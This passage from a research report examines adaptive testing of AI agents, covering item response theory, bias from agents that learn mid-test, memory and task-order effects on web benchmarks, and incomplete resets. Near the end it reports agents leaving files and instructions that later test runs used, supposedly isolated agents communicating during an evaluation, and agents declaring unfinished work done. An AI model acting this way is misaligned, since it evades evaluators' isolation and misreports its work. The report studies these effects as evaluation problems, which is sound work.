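That prediction was off by 0.79 logits on average. Random selection without the prediction needed about ten tasks to match that accuracy. The advantage then shrank, and by about 40 tasks the adaptive and random methods had similar errors. At the June 2026 prices that Shi and colleagues collected, ten tasks cost $14 to $19, so the saving is modest unless developers test many combinations. The saving also depends on already knowing the agent's model and scaffold, since the method can't predict an agent's ability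 when either is entirely new.

Johnson and Helm found a more lasting advantage on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, using 107 and 65 agents. For each agent they tested, they calibrated the tasks only on agents with models from other families. The average errors in the reconstructed full score, in percentage points, were:

| Tasks tried | SWE-bench Verified, random | SWE-bench Verified, adaptive | Terminal-Bench 2.0, random | Terminal-Bench 2.0, adaptive |
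|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 13.7 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

By interpolation, five adaptive tasks were about as accurate as 11 random ones on both benchmarks. But part of this gain can't come from adaptation, because the test selects the first task before it has any results. That choice alone reduced the error on SWE-bench Verified from 12.7 to 8.0 points. A fixed set of informative tasks might achieve much of the same improvement. Johnson and Helm's results don't show how much, because they compared adaptive selection only with random selection.

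The main proposal was to use a record of each agent's behaviour as well as whether it succeeded. This record, called a *trace*, contains the agent's commands, edits and error messages. A language model summarises each trace under headings written for that task, and another model turns the summaries into numbers. An agent's predicted score then depends on which earlier agents behaved similarly.

Combining this prediction with item response theory helped most in very short tests. On SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the error from 12.7 to 8.1 points after one random task but made no difference after 20 adaptive tasks. Johnson and Helm estimate that, at $2 per task, getting the error below 10 points would cost $2 with traces and $10 without, ignoring the cost of processing the traces. Combining traces with adaptive selection gave an error of 4.8 points after five tasks, the same as 20 random tasks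 without traces.

### When adapting beats a good fixed set

Adaptive testing helps most when test-takers differ widely in ability, as models do over the course of training. Successive versions of one agent usually differ less, so evaluators can choose a fixed set of test items that suits them all.

The amount of calibration data matters too. *cua-speedrun* (2026) compared ways of choosing 32 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, using only eight agents for calibration. The average error was 4.42 points for an optimised fixed set, 5.08 for random selection balanced by difficulty, and 8.08 for a method based on a one-parameter ability model. Eight agents are probably too few to estimate task difficulties reliably, as the ability model requires, whereas a balanced fixed set needs only a rough ordering of tasks from easy to hard.

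An item bank can also have too few tasks at some levels of ability. *SecProbe* (2026) addresses this by generating new cybersecurity tasks for coding agents and adding them to the bank at the levels where the existing tasks provide too little information. Starting from the same 150 tasks, this method reached its precision target with a total of 244, compared with 328 for random generation.

Most of these comparisons may also underestimate how well a fixed test can do. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, choose a fixed set of questions whose results are closely related to the full score but not to one another. They then predict the full score by regression, without estimating ability. With 30 or more calibration models, this was more accurate than the fixed sets based on item response theory, but it performed poorly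 with very few. The regression requires every model to answer the same questions, so it can't be used in an adaptive test without changes.

A fixed set of tasks balanced by difficulty is the sensible default for repeated checks of one agent, especially if the tasks can run in parallel. Adaptive selection is worth the extra work when tasks are expensive to run, the agents' abilities vary widely or are unknown, and there are enough earlier results to fit a good model. If an agent has several distinct strengths, the model must include more than one ability, because a short adaptive test based on a single ability can be less accurate than a test of randomly chosen tasks.

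## What goes wrong when the agent learns during the test?

When an agent learns during a test, its earlier answers no longer reflect its ability (Sigfrid, Fackle-Fornius and Miller, 2024, *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model*).

### A test of 100 items

Suppose an agent's ability starts at 0 and rises by 0.02 logits after every item, whatever the result. By the 100th item, it has reached 1.98. If targeting is perfect, so that each Rasch item's difficulty equals the agent's current ability, the agent has an even chance of success each time and should succeed on about 50 of the 100 items.

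A model with fixed ability looks for the one value, $\hat\theta$, at which the expected number of successes is also 50:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{100} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat\theta - b_k)}} = 50, \qquad b_k = 0.02\,(k-1)$$

The difficulties are evenly spaced from 0 to 1.98, so the ability estimate is their midpoint, 0.99, which is also the agent's average ability during the test. The total information at that estimate is 23.1, which gives a standard error of 0.21. The usual 95% interval, from 0.58 to 1.40, excludes both the agent's starting ability and its final ability, which are each nearly five standard errors from the estimate.

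The example uses the expected number of successes, 50, but luck would typically move the estimate by about 0.2 in a single run. It also assumes steady learning, while real agents rarely learn at a constant rate and may learn more from some items than from others.

A change of this size is realistic, though. Albano, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing in Early Education*, found that items in a 20-item literacy test became 0.024 logits harder with each later position, or 0.46 logits from first to last. That drift went in the opposite direction from learning, but a model that assumes fixed ability averages over a decline in the same way.

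### What the score and its standard error describe

An agent whose ability stayed at 0.99 throughout, or fell from 1.98 to 0, would get the same score as the one that rose from 0 to 1.98. The score gives neither the final ability, which matters to an evaluator who plans to use the agent with its memory intact, nor the starting ability, which matters to one who plans to wipe the memory first.

The standard error of 0.21 roughly measures how much the average would vary between repeated runs, but it is far too small to use as a margin of error for the starting or final ability. An adaptive test that relies on it will also stop too soon. With a stopping threshold of 0.30, the test would end after about 45 items with an estimate of 0.44, when the agent's ability had already reached 0.88.

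Some kinds of learning make the standard error wrong even for the average. In the example, the agent learns equally from success and failure. Once the agent's starting ability and an item's position are known, one result doesn't help predict the next, so only the assumption of fixed ability fails. In *Dynamic Generalizations of the Rasch Model*, Verhelst and Glas likewise distinguish models of change within a session that violate local independence from those that don't.

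If the agent learns only from its successes, local independence fails too. Lozano and Revuelta (2021) warn in *A Bayesian Generalized Explanatory Item Response Model to Account for Learning* that ignoring such dependence leads to incorrect estimates and standard errors. In an extreme case, 100 items might form 50 pairs, where solving the first item always enables the agent to solve the second, and failing the first always means failing both. The 100 results would then contain only as much information as 50 independent ones. The correct standard error would be about 0.28, but the model would give 0.20. *The Effects of Local Item Dependence on Estimates of Ability* found the same kind of error in a series of puzzles, where treating dependent items as independent greatly overstated the information they gave.

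### Items that lag behind the agent

A real adaptive test can't match items to the agent's current ability as closely as we assumed in the example, because it sets each item's difficulty from the estimate so far. That estimate is roughly the average of the agent's past abilities, which rises only half as fast as the ability itself.

By the 100th item, the agent's ability is 1.98, but the computer chooses an item of difficulty 0.98. The agent's chance of success has risen from 50% to 73%. It should succeed on about 62 of the 100 items, but because the items were below its ability, the final estimate is still about 0.99.

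At this rate of learning, the lag reduces the information only slightly. An item that is 1 logit too easy still provides about four fifths as much information as a well-targeted one, so the bias is a much bigger problem than the poor targeting. If the agent learned 0.05 logits per item, the last item would be 2.5 logits too easy and would provide less than a third as much information as a well-targeted one.

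A rising success rate is a useful warning sign that the agent may be learning during the test, since an adaptive test should keep an unchanging agent's success rate near 50%. But the rate can also rise for other reasons, such as later items being easier than their listed difficulty. Truong and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in schools that use AI tutors. A student who does well on questions the tutor selected may have learned a lot, or the tutor may have selected easy questions.

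### Item choice can change what the agent learns

Truong and colleagues write learning within a session as

$$\theta_{t+1} = L(\theta_t, z_t, y_t)$$

The agent's ability after an item depends on its current ability $\theta_t$, the item's parameters $z_t$ and the result $y_t$. In an adaptive test, each result also determines the next item. A lucky answer can therefore change what the agent learns later.

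Suppose two agents both have ability 0, and every item harder than 0.3 involves a technique that adds 1 logit to the ability of any agent that encounters it. Both start with an item of difficulty 0, and one succeeds by luck while the other fails. With the standard normal prior used earlier, the computer then gives the lucky agent an item of difficulty 0.40, and the agent picks up the technique. The other agent gets an item of difficulty −0.40, which doesn't involve the technique.

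The unlucky agent will encounter the technique only if a run of successes raises its estimate above 0.3, which becomes less likely as answers accumulate and keep the estimate near 0. If the agent never encounters it, the two final scores will differ by about a logit. Both scores will be roughly accurate for the agents as they are at the end of the test, but the test itself will have caused the difference between them.

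Adaptive selection can also narrow the gap between a lucky agent and an unlucky one. If each success raises an agent's ability by 0.2 logits and failures add nothing, the lucky agent has a 45% chance of success on its next item. The unlucky one has a 60% chance on its easier item, so it is more likely to learn. Whether the test amplifies or dampens early luck depends on how the agent learns, which the evaluator usually doesn't know.

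Mislevy and Chang's result on adaptive selection still holds when the agent learns during the test. The selection part of the likelihood has no effect on the estimate, but the response part is wrong because it uses the same ability θ for every answer.

### Practice can make late items look easy

Learning can also distort the item bank before the adaptive test begins. Suppose evaluators calibrated the items on earlier agents that all attempted them in the same order and learned r logits per item. For the item in position k, the log-odds of success are

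$$\theta + r(k-1) - b_k = \theta - \bigl[\,b_k - r(k-1)\,\bigr]$$

where θ is the agent's starting ability. The results determine only the quantity in square brackets. With r = 0.02, an item of difficulty 1 in position 51 produces exactly the same results as an item of difficulty 0 would if nobody learned anything. A fixed-ability model will list its difficulty as 0. If a new agent of ability 0 then gets this item first, the computer expects a 50% chance of success, but the real chance is 27%.

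Testing more agents in the same order gives a more precise estimate of the bracketed quantity but can't separate its two parts. *Modeling Multiple Item Context Effects With Generalized Linear Mixed Models* describes this problem in large school assessments, where the order of the subjects sometimes coincides completely with the position of the question blocks. Fatigue has the opposite effect to practice. *Effect of Fatigue and Item Order On Students' Performance*, on examinations for medical students, notes that items placed late in a calibration test may look harder than they are.

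According to *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA*, adaptive tests are particularly exposed to these errors because they hold the items' listed difficulties fixed throughout the test and tend to use particular items in particular positions. The design for PISA, an international school assessment, therefore balances the positions in which items appear.

This happened with the GRE in October 1978, when the analytical questions in a new edition proved harder than expected. The Educational Testing Service, which produces the test, had estimated their difficulty by trying them out in the fifth section of earlier tests. *Investigation of Practice Effects on Item Types in the Graduate Record Examinations* (Swinton, Wild and Wallmark, 1983) examined whether candidates had found the questions easier there because they had already practised on similar ones.

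In April 1979, they gave different groups of candidates the same sets of questions in different orders. Almost 17,000 people took part, in twelve randomly formed groups. These are the average scores across three versions of each set, after an adjustment for verbal and quantitative ability:

| Type of question | Questions | Score when the set came first | Score when it came second |
|---|---|---|---|
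| Analysis of explanations | 40 | 17.9 | 20.3 |
| Logical diagrams | 15 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Analytical and logical reasoning | 15 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Practice helped with two of the three types of question. A further study in June 1980 confirmed this and found no practice effect for the verbal and quantitative questions. The test's producers removed the two affected types in 1981.

The gain varied so much between question types that subtracting the same amount for each position would not have fixed the difficulties. It would have overcorrected the reasoning questions.

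### Skill, format and memory in Harlow's monkeys

The explanation questions had complicated instructions, so candidates may have been getting used to the format more than improving their reasoning. A test-taker's score can rise during a test because they improve at the skill, become familiar with the format, or remember particular items. Improvement in the skill should carry over to other tasks that need it. Familiarity with the format helps only on similar tests, and remembering an item helps only if that item or a very similar one comes up again.

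In 1949, the psychologist Harry Harlow reported a classic demonstration of learning across tasks. Rhesus monkeys chose between two objects, one of which earned a food reward. The same object earned the reward for several trials, and then a new problem began with two new objects. *Harlow, Harry* (Thomas, 2012) describes the typical version, with six trials per problem and the rewarded object chosen at random. A monkey can only guess on the first trial, but the result shows which object is right. From the second trial on, the monkey can always succeed by choosing the same object again if it earned food and switching if it didn't.

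*Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that Harlow's monkeys, given 344 problems, were right on 52% of second trials in the first eight problems and on over 90% in the last 112. If a monkey either knows the answer or guesses, it knew the answer about 4% of the time at the start and over 80% at the end. A single ability estimate for the whole series would not describe either stage.

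The monkeys can't have improved by remembering answers, since each problem used new objects. Medin also rules out familiarity with the apparatus as the explanation, because monkeys in these experiments typically got extensive practice moving objects to find food before the problems began.

It is harder to say whether the monkeys learned a skill or a format in the broader sense. *Structure learning in action* distinguishes learning which object earns the reward in one problem from learning the rule that all the problems share. That rule is useful only where the same choice keeps earning the reward. But the learning did carry over to some extent. *Going back to "basics"* (Rivas-Blanco, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Harlow next gave the monkeys problems in which the rewarded object switched, they did consistently better than in the first series.

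Harlow doubted that the monkeys remembered individual problems, and expected them to do little better than chance if they saw old problems again. Later experiments showed that monkeys can remember problems very well. In one that Medin reviews, four monkeys trained extensively on 72 pairs of objects still chose correctly about 90% of the time after one to seven months. A test that reused objects could therefore have measured memory of those objects as well as knowledge of the rule.

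People may gain very little from seeing a test question twice. *The Impact of Repeated Exposure to Items* found that repeated questions were only 0.029 logits easier on the second attempt, relative to new ones. Candidates changed about 15% of their answers from wrong to right and 11% from right to wrong. An agent that saves its solutions to a file could gain much more.

The monkey experiments also suggest that the choice of items affects learning. In one study that Medin describes, monkeys given 2,000 training trials on just six problems did no better on new problems than monkeys without that training. In another, monkeys that had practised only on new problems later did better than monkeys whose practice included many repeated ones. The objects do not always need to vary, though. Five monkeys that practised on 216 problems made from only four objects did very well on new problems straight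 away, perhaps because the rewarded object kept changing. The number of items an agent has tried is therefore a poor guide to how much it has learned.

### Longer tests increase the error

Evaluators usually get a more accurate score by adding items, but this fails if the agent keeps learning. If ability rises by r logits per item, after n items the estimate is about rn/2 below the final ability, while the standard error is about $2/\sqrt{n}$. The error measured in standard errors is therefore about

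$$\frac{rn/2}{2/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{r\,n^{3/2}}{4}$$

Doubling the length of the test makes this ratio almost three times as large. With r = 0.02, and allowing for less accurate targeting in the longer tests, the figures are:

| Items | Final ability | Estimate | Standard error | Error in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| 25 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 1.7 |
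| 100 | 1.98 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 4.8 |
| 200 | 3.98 | 1.99 | 0.16 | 12.3 |

If the learning stops, adding more items reduces the bias, but slowly. Suppose the agent's ability stays at 1.98 after the first 100 items. After 400 items, the estimate is still about 0.25 too low, with a standard error of about 0.10. The test would need around 2,450 items before the bias was as small as the standard error.

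Learning early in the test distorts the estimate of final ability less. If the agent gained the same 2 logits within its first ten items and then stopped improving, a 100-item test would underestimate its final ability by only about 0.1 logits. Language models may learn this way from the text in their context. Truong and colleagues suggest that such learning may level off more sharply than human learning, and note that it disappears once the earlier text is gone. The estimate would still be far above the agent's starting ability.

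An evaluator can often ignore the bias from learning if the test is short or the agent learns slowly. If the agent learns 0.02 logits per item, the bias is too small to matter in a ten-item test. In a 100-item test, the bias stays below half a standard error if the agent learns less than 0.002 logits per item, or 0.2 logits over the whole test.

Learning also does little harm if the evaluator only wants the average ability over a run of that length, provided that the listed difficulties are right and the agent doesn't learn more from success than from failure. Rankings can also stay accurate if every agent learns at the same rate and takes the same number of items, because learning then raises all the estimates by about the same amount. But if the test stops at a precision threshold, some agents will answer more items than others, and learning will raise their estimates more.

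## How much do memory and task order change the scores of AI agents?

On ordinary web tasks, adding memory has changed agents' average scores by up to about seven points, and task order can determine whether they rise or fall. The effect of memory is much larger when later tasks depend on information from earlier ones. These measurements come from fixed or shuffled sequences of tasks, not from adaptive tests.

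### How a memory-based agent works

A memory-based agent learns without any change to its language model. After each task, a model reads the record of what the agent did and writes a short text, such as a lesson or a list of steps. The agent saves this text and includes some or all of its saved texts in its prompt on later tasks.

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies two methods of this kind. Agent Workflow Memory records a workflow of two to five steps after each successful task. For example, a workflow for finding the main contributors to a software project is to open the project's page, click on "Commits" and then click on "Contributors". The agent sees all its workflows on every later task. ReasoningBank records up to three lessons after each task, whether the agent succeeded or failed. These lessons are more general than workflows, and the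 method later retrieves only those that seem most relevant.

With both methods, the result of one task affects what the agent reads on later ones, so local independence can fail.

### The same tasks in three orders

Ye and colleagues tested both methods on three sets of tasks that an agent carries out in a web browser. WebArena has 812 tasks on sites such as a shop, a forum and a map. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that also involve images, and SCUBA has 267 tasks in customer-management software. The agents used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Ye and colleagues ran every condition three times, and they tried WebArena and VisualWebArena in the default order and in two shuffled orders. The average success rates, in percent, were:

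| Condition | WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | WebArena, ReasoningBank | VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8 | 54.8 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| Default order | 54.1 | 56.3 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| First shuffled order | 49.1 | 49.8 | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| Second shuffled order | 49.8 | 50.7 | 52.9 | 56.4 |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the agent's score by 1.5 points over no memory when tasks came in the default order, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). With six runs per condition, the gain was 1.4 points and still not significant (p = 0.07). When the tasks were shuffled, the agent with ReasoningBank scored about 4.5 points lower than with no memory, and about 6 points lower than with the same memory in the default order.

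Most of the loss came from two sites. ReasoningBank's success rate fell from 59.3% to about 46% on GitLab, a site for software projects, and from 52.8% to about 43% on the shopping site. It hardly changed on the forum. On VisualWebArena, shuffling the tasks didn't hurt ReasoningBank.

Two other models showed smaller losses on WebArena. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank scored 51.0% in the default order and 48.0% in a shuffled one, compared with 49.0% without memory. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, it scored 40.5% in the default order and 37.0% in a shuffled one, compared with 40.6% without memory.

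This evidence is incomplete because the agent without memory has only one score, not one for each task order. If earlier tasks leave changes on the websites, shuffling the order could have lowered that agent's score too, and part of the loss would then be unrelated to memory.

### Memory can make results less repeatable

Even without memory, an agent's score varies between identical runs. On the GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. On 48 tasks that involve several sites, the gap was 2.1 points without memory and 10.4 points with ReasoningBank.

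The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory than without it in 10 of the 12 task groups for ReasoningBank and 7 of the 12 for Agent Workflow Memory. A standard deviation based on three runs is very imprecise, so the individual increases mean little, but ten out of twelve is hard to attribute to chance. The pattern was weaker for other models. ReasoningBank increased the standard deviation in 7 of 12 groups with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

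A plausible explanation for the increase is that a lucky success or an unlucky failure early in the run changes what the agent writes down, and that text then affects many later tasks. Without memory, luck on one task affects only that task's score.

### Is it the climb in difficulty that helps?

The default task order ran roughly from easy to hard. In two of the three task sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory succeeded on about 75% of the first tasks but on fewer than 40% of those after number 150. They suspect that the benchmarks' writers started with simple tasks and moved on to harder ones. They describe this hidden curriculum as necessary for the memory methods to work.

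Their experiment doesn't establish this, because shuffling changes more than the trend in difficulty. It can also separate similar tasks that the default order kept together. *LifeMem* (2026) tested a memory agent that scored 44.1 with GPT-4o-mini when similar tasks came together and 39.6 when they came in random order. With a DeepSeek model, the scores were 48.0 and 44.3. When the tasks came in random order but the agent waited until it had records of five tasks of the same type before adding them to memory, it recovered 45% of the loss with the first model and 65% with the second. So some of the harm from a random order seems to come from how the agent updates its memory.

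The most direct test of the curriculum explanation points the other way. *Evo-Memory* (2025) gave three memory agents the same tasks from easy to hard and from hard to easy, in two simulated worlds where agents carry out household tasks and science experiments. These are the average success rates:

| Memory method | Easy to hard | Hard to easy |
|---|---|---|
| ExpRecent | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| ExpRAG | 0.57 | 0.69 |
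| ReMem | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All three did better when they started with the hard tasks. The suggested explanation is that experience from hard tasks transfers better. The differences for ExpRecent and ReMem are small enough to be noise, given how much memory agents vary between runs, but nothing here suggests that starting with easy tasks helps.

In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) arranged 100 tasks in each of five fields, such as law and finance, from easy to hard, and tried to place tasks that teach a skill before tasks that need it. The agents received feedback after each task and could write reusable instructions for themselves. These agents scored higher than agents that were reset before every task in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, and by 0.071 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. This gain is more consistent than the one Ye and colleagues found. But it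 doesn't show how much the order contributed, because the comparison is with reset agents rather than agents that did the tasks in a random order.

Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with the format. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the success rate on healthcare questions that require one exact answer rose from 32% to 86%. An agent could improve that much by learning from feedback how to phrase its answers, without knowing any more medicine.

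Guan and colleagues also tested agents that kept their earlier tasks and feedback in the prompt but couldn't write instructions. These agents averaged 0.585, about the same as agents that could write instructions (0.582) and higher than reset agents (0.469). An evaluator who turns off an agent's memory store but runs the whole test in one conversation may therefore still get most of the carryover.

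### Mixing different kinds of task

*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory methods with three models on 300 tasks, 50 from each of six benchmarks. Compared with no memory, the average gain was 1.37 points when agents had a separate memory for each benchmark, 0.75 points when they worked through one benchmark after another with a shared memory, and 0.90 points when they did all the tasks in a mixed order with a shared memory.

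Yan and colleagues stress that mixing tasks from different benchmarks gave higher scores than running the benchmarks one after another in 10 of 15 combinations of model and method. A split of 10 to 5 could easily be chance, and the average difference was only 0.15 points. Some individual results were also very unstable. On 50 telephone-support tasks, one method with GPT-5.4 averaged 50%, with a standard deviation of 36 points across three shuffles of the same tasks.

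ACE, a memory method that puts all its lessons into the prompt, gained 2.3 points with a separate memory for each benchmark but lost 1.3 points in the mixed order. The three methods that retrieve only relevant entries did best in the mixed order. This fits the VisualWebArena results, where shuffling hurt the method that shows the agent everything in memory but not the one that retrieves entries. Both methods lost points on WebArena, though, so retrieval doesn't always prevent losses.

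It is also hard to predict which agents will benefit from memory. GPT-5.4, the weakest of the three models in this study, did worse with memory in 11 of 15 combinations, while the two stronger models did better in 27 of 30. Yan and colleagues think that a weaker model has too few successes to learn from. Ye and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion by comparing their results with earlier studies. In the original test of ReasoningBank, memory raised the score on 684 WebArena tasks from 46.7% to 53.9%. Ye and colleagues' agent already scored 55.3% on those tasks without memory, and memory added little. Both groups could be right if memory most helps agents of middling ability, but neither study tested that.

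### Lessons that don't apply

Ye and colleagues read some of what the agents had written to find out why memory did harm. Many lessons were reasonable in general but useless in the test. For example, the agents could only use a browser, yet they kept advising themselves to use a website's programming interface. They also told themselves to ask the user for confirmation when no user was there to answer, and an agent that followed this advice could wait until its time ran out.

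Other bad lessons came from ambiguous tasks. One asked the agent to "show me something" that could help with teeth grinding. The correct response was to find a mouth guard in the online shop, but the agent gave medical advice and failed. It then wrote itself a lesson about collecting details of a patient's condition before giving advice. In another case, the agent correctly answered that a customer had spent $0.00, but the automatic check marked this wrong because the expected answer was "0". The agent concluded that it should look for purchases under other accounts.

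An accidental success can be just as misleading. When the map site failed to load a route, one agent calculated the straight-line distance between two places and multiplied it by 1.3 to estimate the driving distance. The answer happened to pass, so the agent saved the method. The earlier it did so, the more often it used the method in later tasks.

To reduce such errors, Ye and colleagues gave the lesson-writing model the scoring criteria for the finished task, a record of which clicks and entries had failed, and instructions not to suggest things the agent couldn't do. ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second, and stayed about the same in the default order. Ye and colleagues report that this recovered 31% of the loss. An agent in real use would rarely get all of this help, and even with it, the scores in both shuffled orders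 remained below the 54.8% that the agent achieved without memory.

### Learning that the success rate misses

An agent can learn a lot without succeeding more often. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Eval*, gave five agents the same task three times in a row, followed by two variants with different details, such as another file name or website. They counted the tokens that each agent used as well as its successes. For twelve easy tasks, the average number of tokens per attempt, in thousands, was:

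| Agent | First attempt | Third attempt | First variant | Second variant | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 199 | 64 | 96 | 140 | 95% |
| OpenClaw | 1,905 | 1,119 | 869 | 898 | 97% |
| Hermes | 356 | 227 | 234 | 299 | 65% |
| Claude Code | 252 | 100 | 172 | 105 | 92% |
| Codex | 129 | 115 | 107 | 158 | 85% |

GenericAgent used 68% fewer tokens on its third attempt than on its first. Its success rate was already close to 100%, so a test that records only success or failure could show almost none of this improvement. On the second variant of the task, GenericAgent used only 30% fewer tokens than on the first attempt, which suggests that part of what it had learned was specific to the original task. But Jiang, Ma and colleagues didn't give the variants to fresh agents, so the second variant may just have required more work.

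In other sequences, the agents did three unrelated tasks between the first attempt and the next. GenericAgent still kept much of its advantage, using a median of 35% fewer tokens on the original task and 29% fewer on a variant. OpenClaw used 13% fewer on the original task but 22% more on a variant. After looking at individual cases, Jiang, Ma and colleagues concluded that OpenClaw sometimes memorised the answer instead of a method.

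They go further and call OpenClaw's progress "pseudo-evolution", because its token use on the median task barely changed between the first and third attempts. But its average token use fell by 41%, so it must have used far fewer tokens on a few tasks. With only twelve tasks, the median and the average can easily lead to different conclusions.

### The same task with and without earlier experience

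An agent's score may rise over a series of tasks because it remembers earlier ones or because the later ones are easier. To separate these causes, *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) runs each later task with and without access to what the agent stored earlier, keeping the model, prompt, tools and scoring the same. The benchmark has 204 episodes in 26 groups. Each group tests whether the agent can remember a fact, repeat a procedure, look up stored information at the right moment or replace an outdated rule. Every episode starts in a new session, so the agent can't read the earlier conversation.

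Xue and colleagues tested seven models with the agent software Hermes. Stored experience raised every model's average score by between 0.13 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 gained the most, going from 0.51 to 0.75. It improved by 0.37 on remembering facts and 0.34 on replacing outdated rules, but by only 0.07 on looking up stored information.

These gains are far larger than those on WebArena because the later tasks leave out a rule or fact that the agent needs and could have stored earlier. The results therefore show how well agents can use information they need, not how much experience helps on ordinary tasks. They give evaluators an idea of how strong carryover can be when one item contains information needed for another.

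The effect of stored experience also depends on the software around the model. Xue and colleagues compared Hermes with three other agent frameworks, all using the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. Three of the four scored 0.12 or 0.13 higher with stored experience, while Agent-Zero scored 0.08 lower. On remembering facts, ZeroClaw gained 0.29 and Agent-Zero lost 0.27. Hermes's overall gain of 0.13 had a spread of 0.04 over three runs, so small differences between frameworks mean little, but Agent-Zero's overall loss is well outside that range.

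### What an adaptive test might do to a learning agent

In an adaptive test with Rasch items and the standard normal prior used earlier, an agent that succeeds on its first three items gets increasingly hard ones, with difficulties of 0, 0.40, 0.74 and 1.04. The items get easier for an agent that fails its first three, with difficulties of 0, −0.40, −0.74 and −1.04. The anytime test, which begins with the simplest environments, would give a strong agent an even longer sequence of increasingly hard tasks.

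An adaptive test gives harder tasks to agents that succeed. If agents learn better when difficulty rises, such a test may give learning agents higher scores than the same tasks in random order would. This is an inference from the results on fixed sequences, and no study seems to have given the same learning agents both an adaptive test and a shuffled one. Few benchmarks vary task order. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLink-Bench*, compared their benchmark with eleven others and found that only four deliberately varied the order of tasks, the spacing between related tasks or the interference from unrelated ones.

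There are good reasons to doubt that the effect would be large. The *Evo-Memory* results suggest that starting with hard tasks may be better, in which case an adaptive test would favour agents that fail early. In a standard adaptive test, the items also get harder only briefly. Once the estimate of the agent's ability settles, the items stay close to that level and keep getting harder only if the agent keeps improving. Finally, an adaptive test is designed to produce a success rate of about 50%, whereas the agent without memory succeeded on about 75% of the early tasks in WebArena's default order, so a method that learns only from successes would have less to learn from.

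If task order affects scores, adaptive testing makes agents harder to compare. A fixed test can give every agent the tasks in the same order, but an adaptive test gives two agents different orders as soon as their results differ, so part of the difference between their scores may come from the order. The 6-point gap between ReasoningBank's default and shuffled scores on WebArena would amount to about 0.24 logits if all the tasks were equally difficult. This is as large as the standard error of an adaptive test with 70 well-targeted Rasch items.

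## Why can some agents and environments not be reset cleanly?

An evaluator could prevent carryover by returning the agent and its environment to the same state before every episode. This is fairly easy when everything that changes is on a computer the evaluator controls, but difficult or impossible when part of the state belongs to another company, has reached other agents, or is physical.

### Where an episode can leave traces

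Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, list ways in which one run can affect the next. They include programs that are still running, queued actions, login credentials, shared storage, outside accounts and the agent's own memory. The table groups these traces by where they remain and adds the ones that a robot can leave:

| Where traces remain | Can the evaluator erase them? | Cost | Sign of a failed reset |
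|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, with a copy of the original weights | Storing and reloading a large file | The agent does better on old tasks even with an empty prompt and memory |
| Context (the text in the prompt) | Yes, by starting a new session | Almost nothing | The agent mentions an earlier task |
| Memory files and skills | Yes, if the evaluator knows where they all are | Seconds | The agent uses a fact or procedure that the task didn't supply |
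| The environment's own data | Yes, if the evaluator hosts the environment | Seconds to a minute | Files or settings differ from the original before the agent starts |
| Outside services | Often only in part | Sometimes a new account | Results depend on which task came first |
| Other agents | Only by resetting every agent that received information | Restarting the whole group | The agent knows something that only another run could have discovered |
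| Physical position and wear | Position yes, wear only by replacing parts | Minutes of labour, or new parts | The same movement no longer has the same result |

Most current agents keep the same weights throughout a test, so weights matter mainly for agents that train between episodes.

Clearing one place where information persists doesn't clear the others. An agent with an empty memory can still find notes it left in a code repository. Casheekar and Tangirala cite a UK AI Security Institute report of an agent leaving instructions and files that agents in later test runs found and used. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated during an evaluation, so their runs were not independent.

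### Leftover work can change which agent wins

Traces in the environment can have a large effect even when the agent itself remembers nothing. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, had three AI agents attempt programming and command-line tasks, and kept 198 cases in which an agent declared the work finished but failed the hidden tests. They then gave five other agents the same tasks, starting from this leftover work, without telling them about the earlier attempt. These are the success rates on the programming tasks, in percent:

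| Agent | Clean start | Start with leftover work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2 | 20.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9 | 15.4 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6 | 33.5 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8 | 13.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1 | 30.6 |

Qwen-3.8-Flash came last from a clean start but second with leftover work. If all the tasks were equally difficult, the leftovers would have made them about 2.5 logits harder for GLM-5.3-Flash but only 0.9 logits harder for Qwen-3.8-Flash. An evaluator therefore couldn't correct for a failed reset by adding the same amount to every agent's score.

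The agents mostly accepted the earlier work instead of checking it against the request. In 59% to 88% of failed attempts, exactly the same hidden tests failed at the end as at the start. In one case, Gemini-3.8-Flash looked at the earlier changes, ran the software's own tests, which all passed, and submitted without changing any files. From a clean start, it had passed all 11 hidden tests it now failed.

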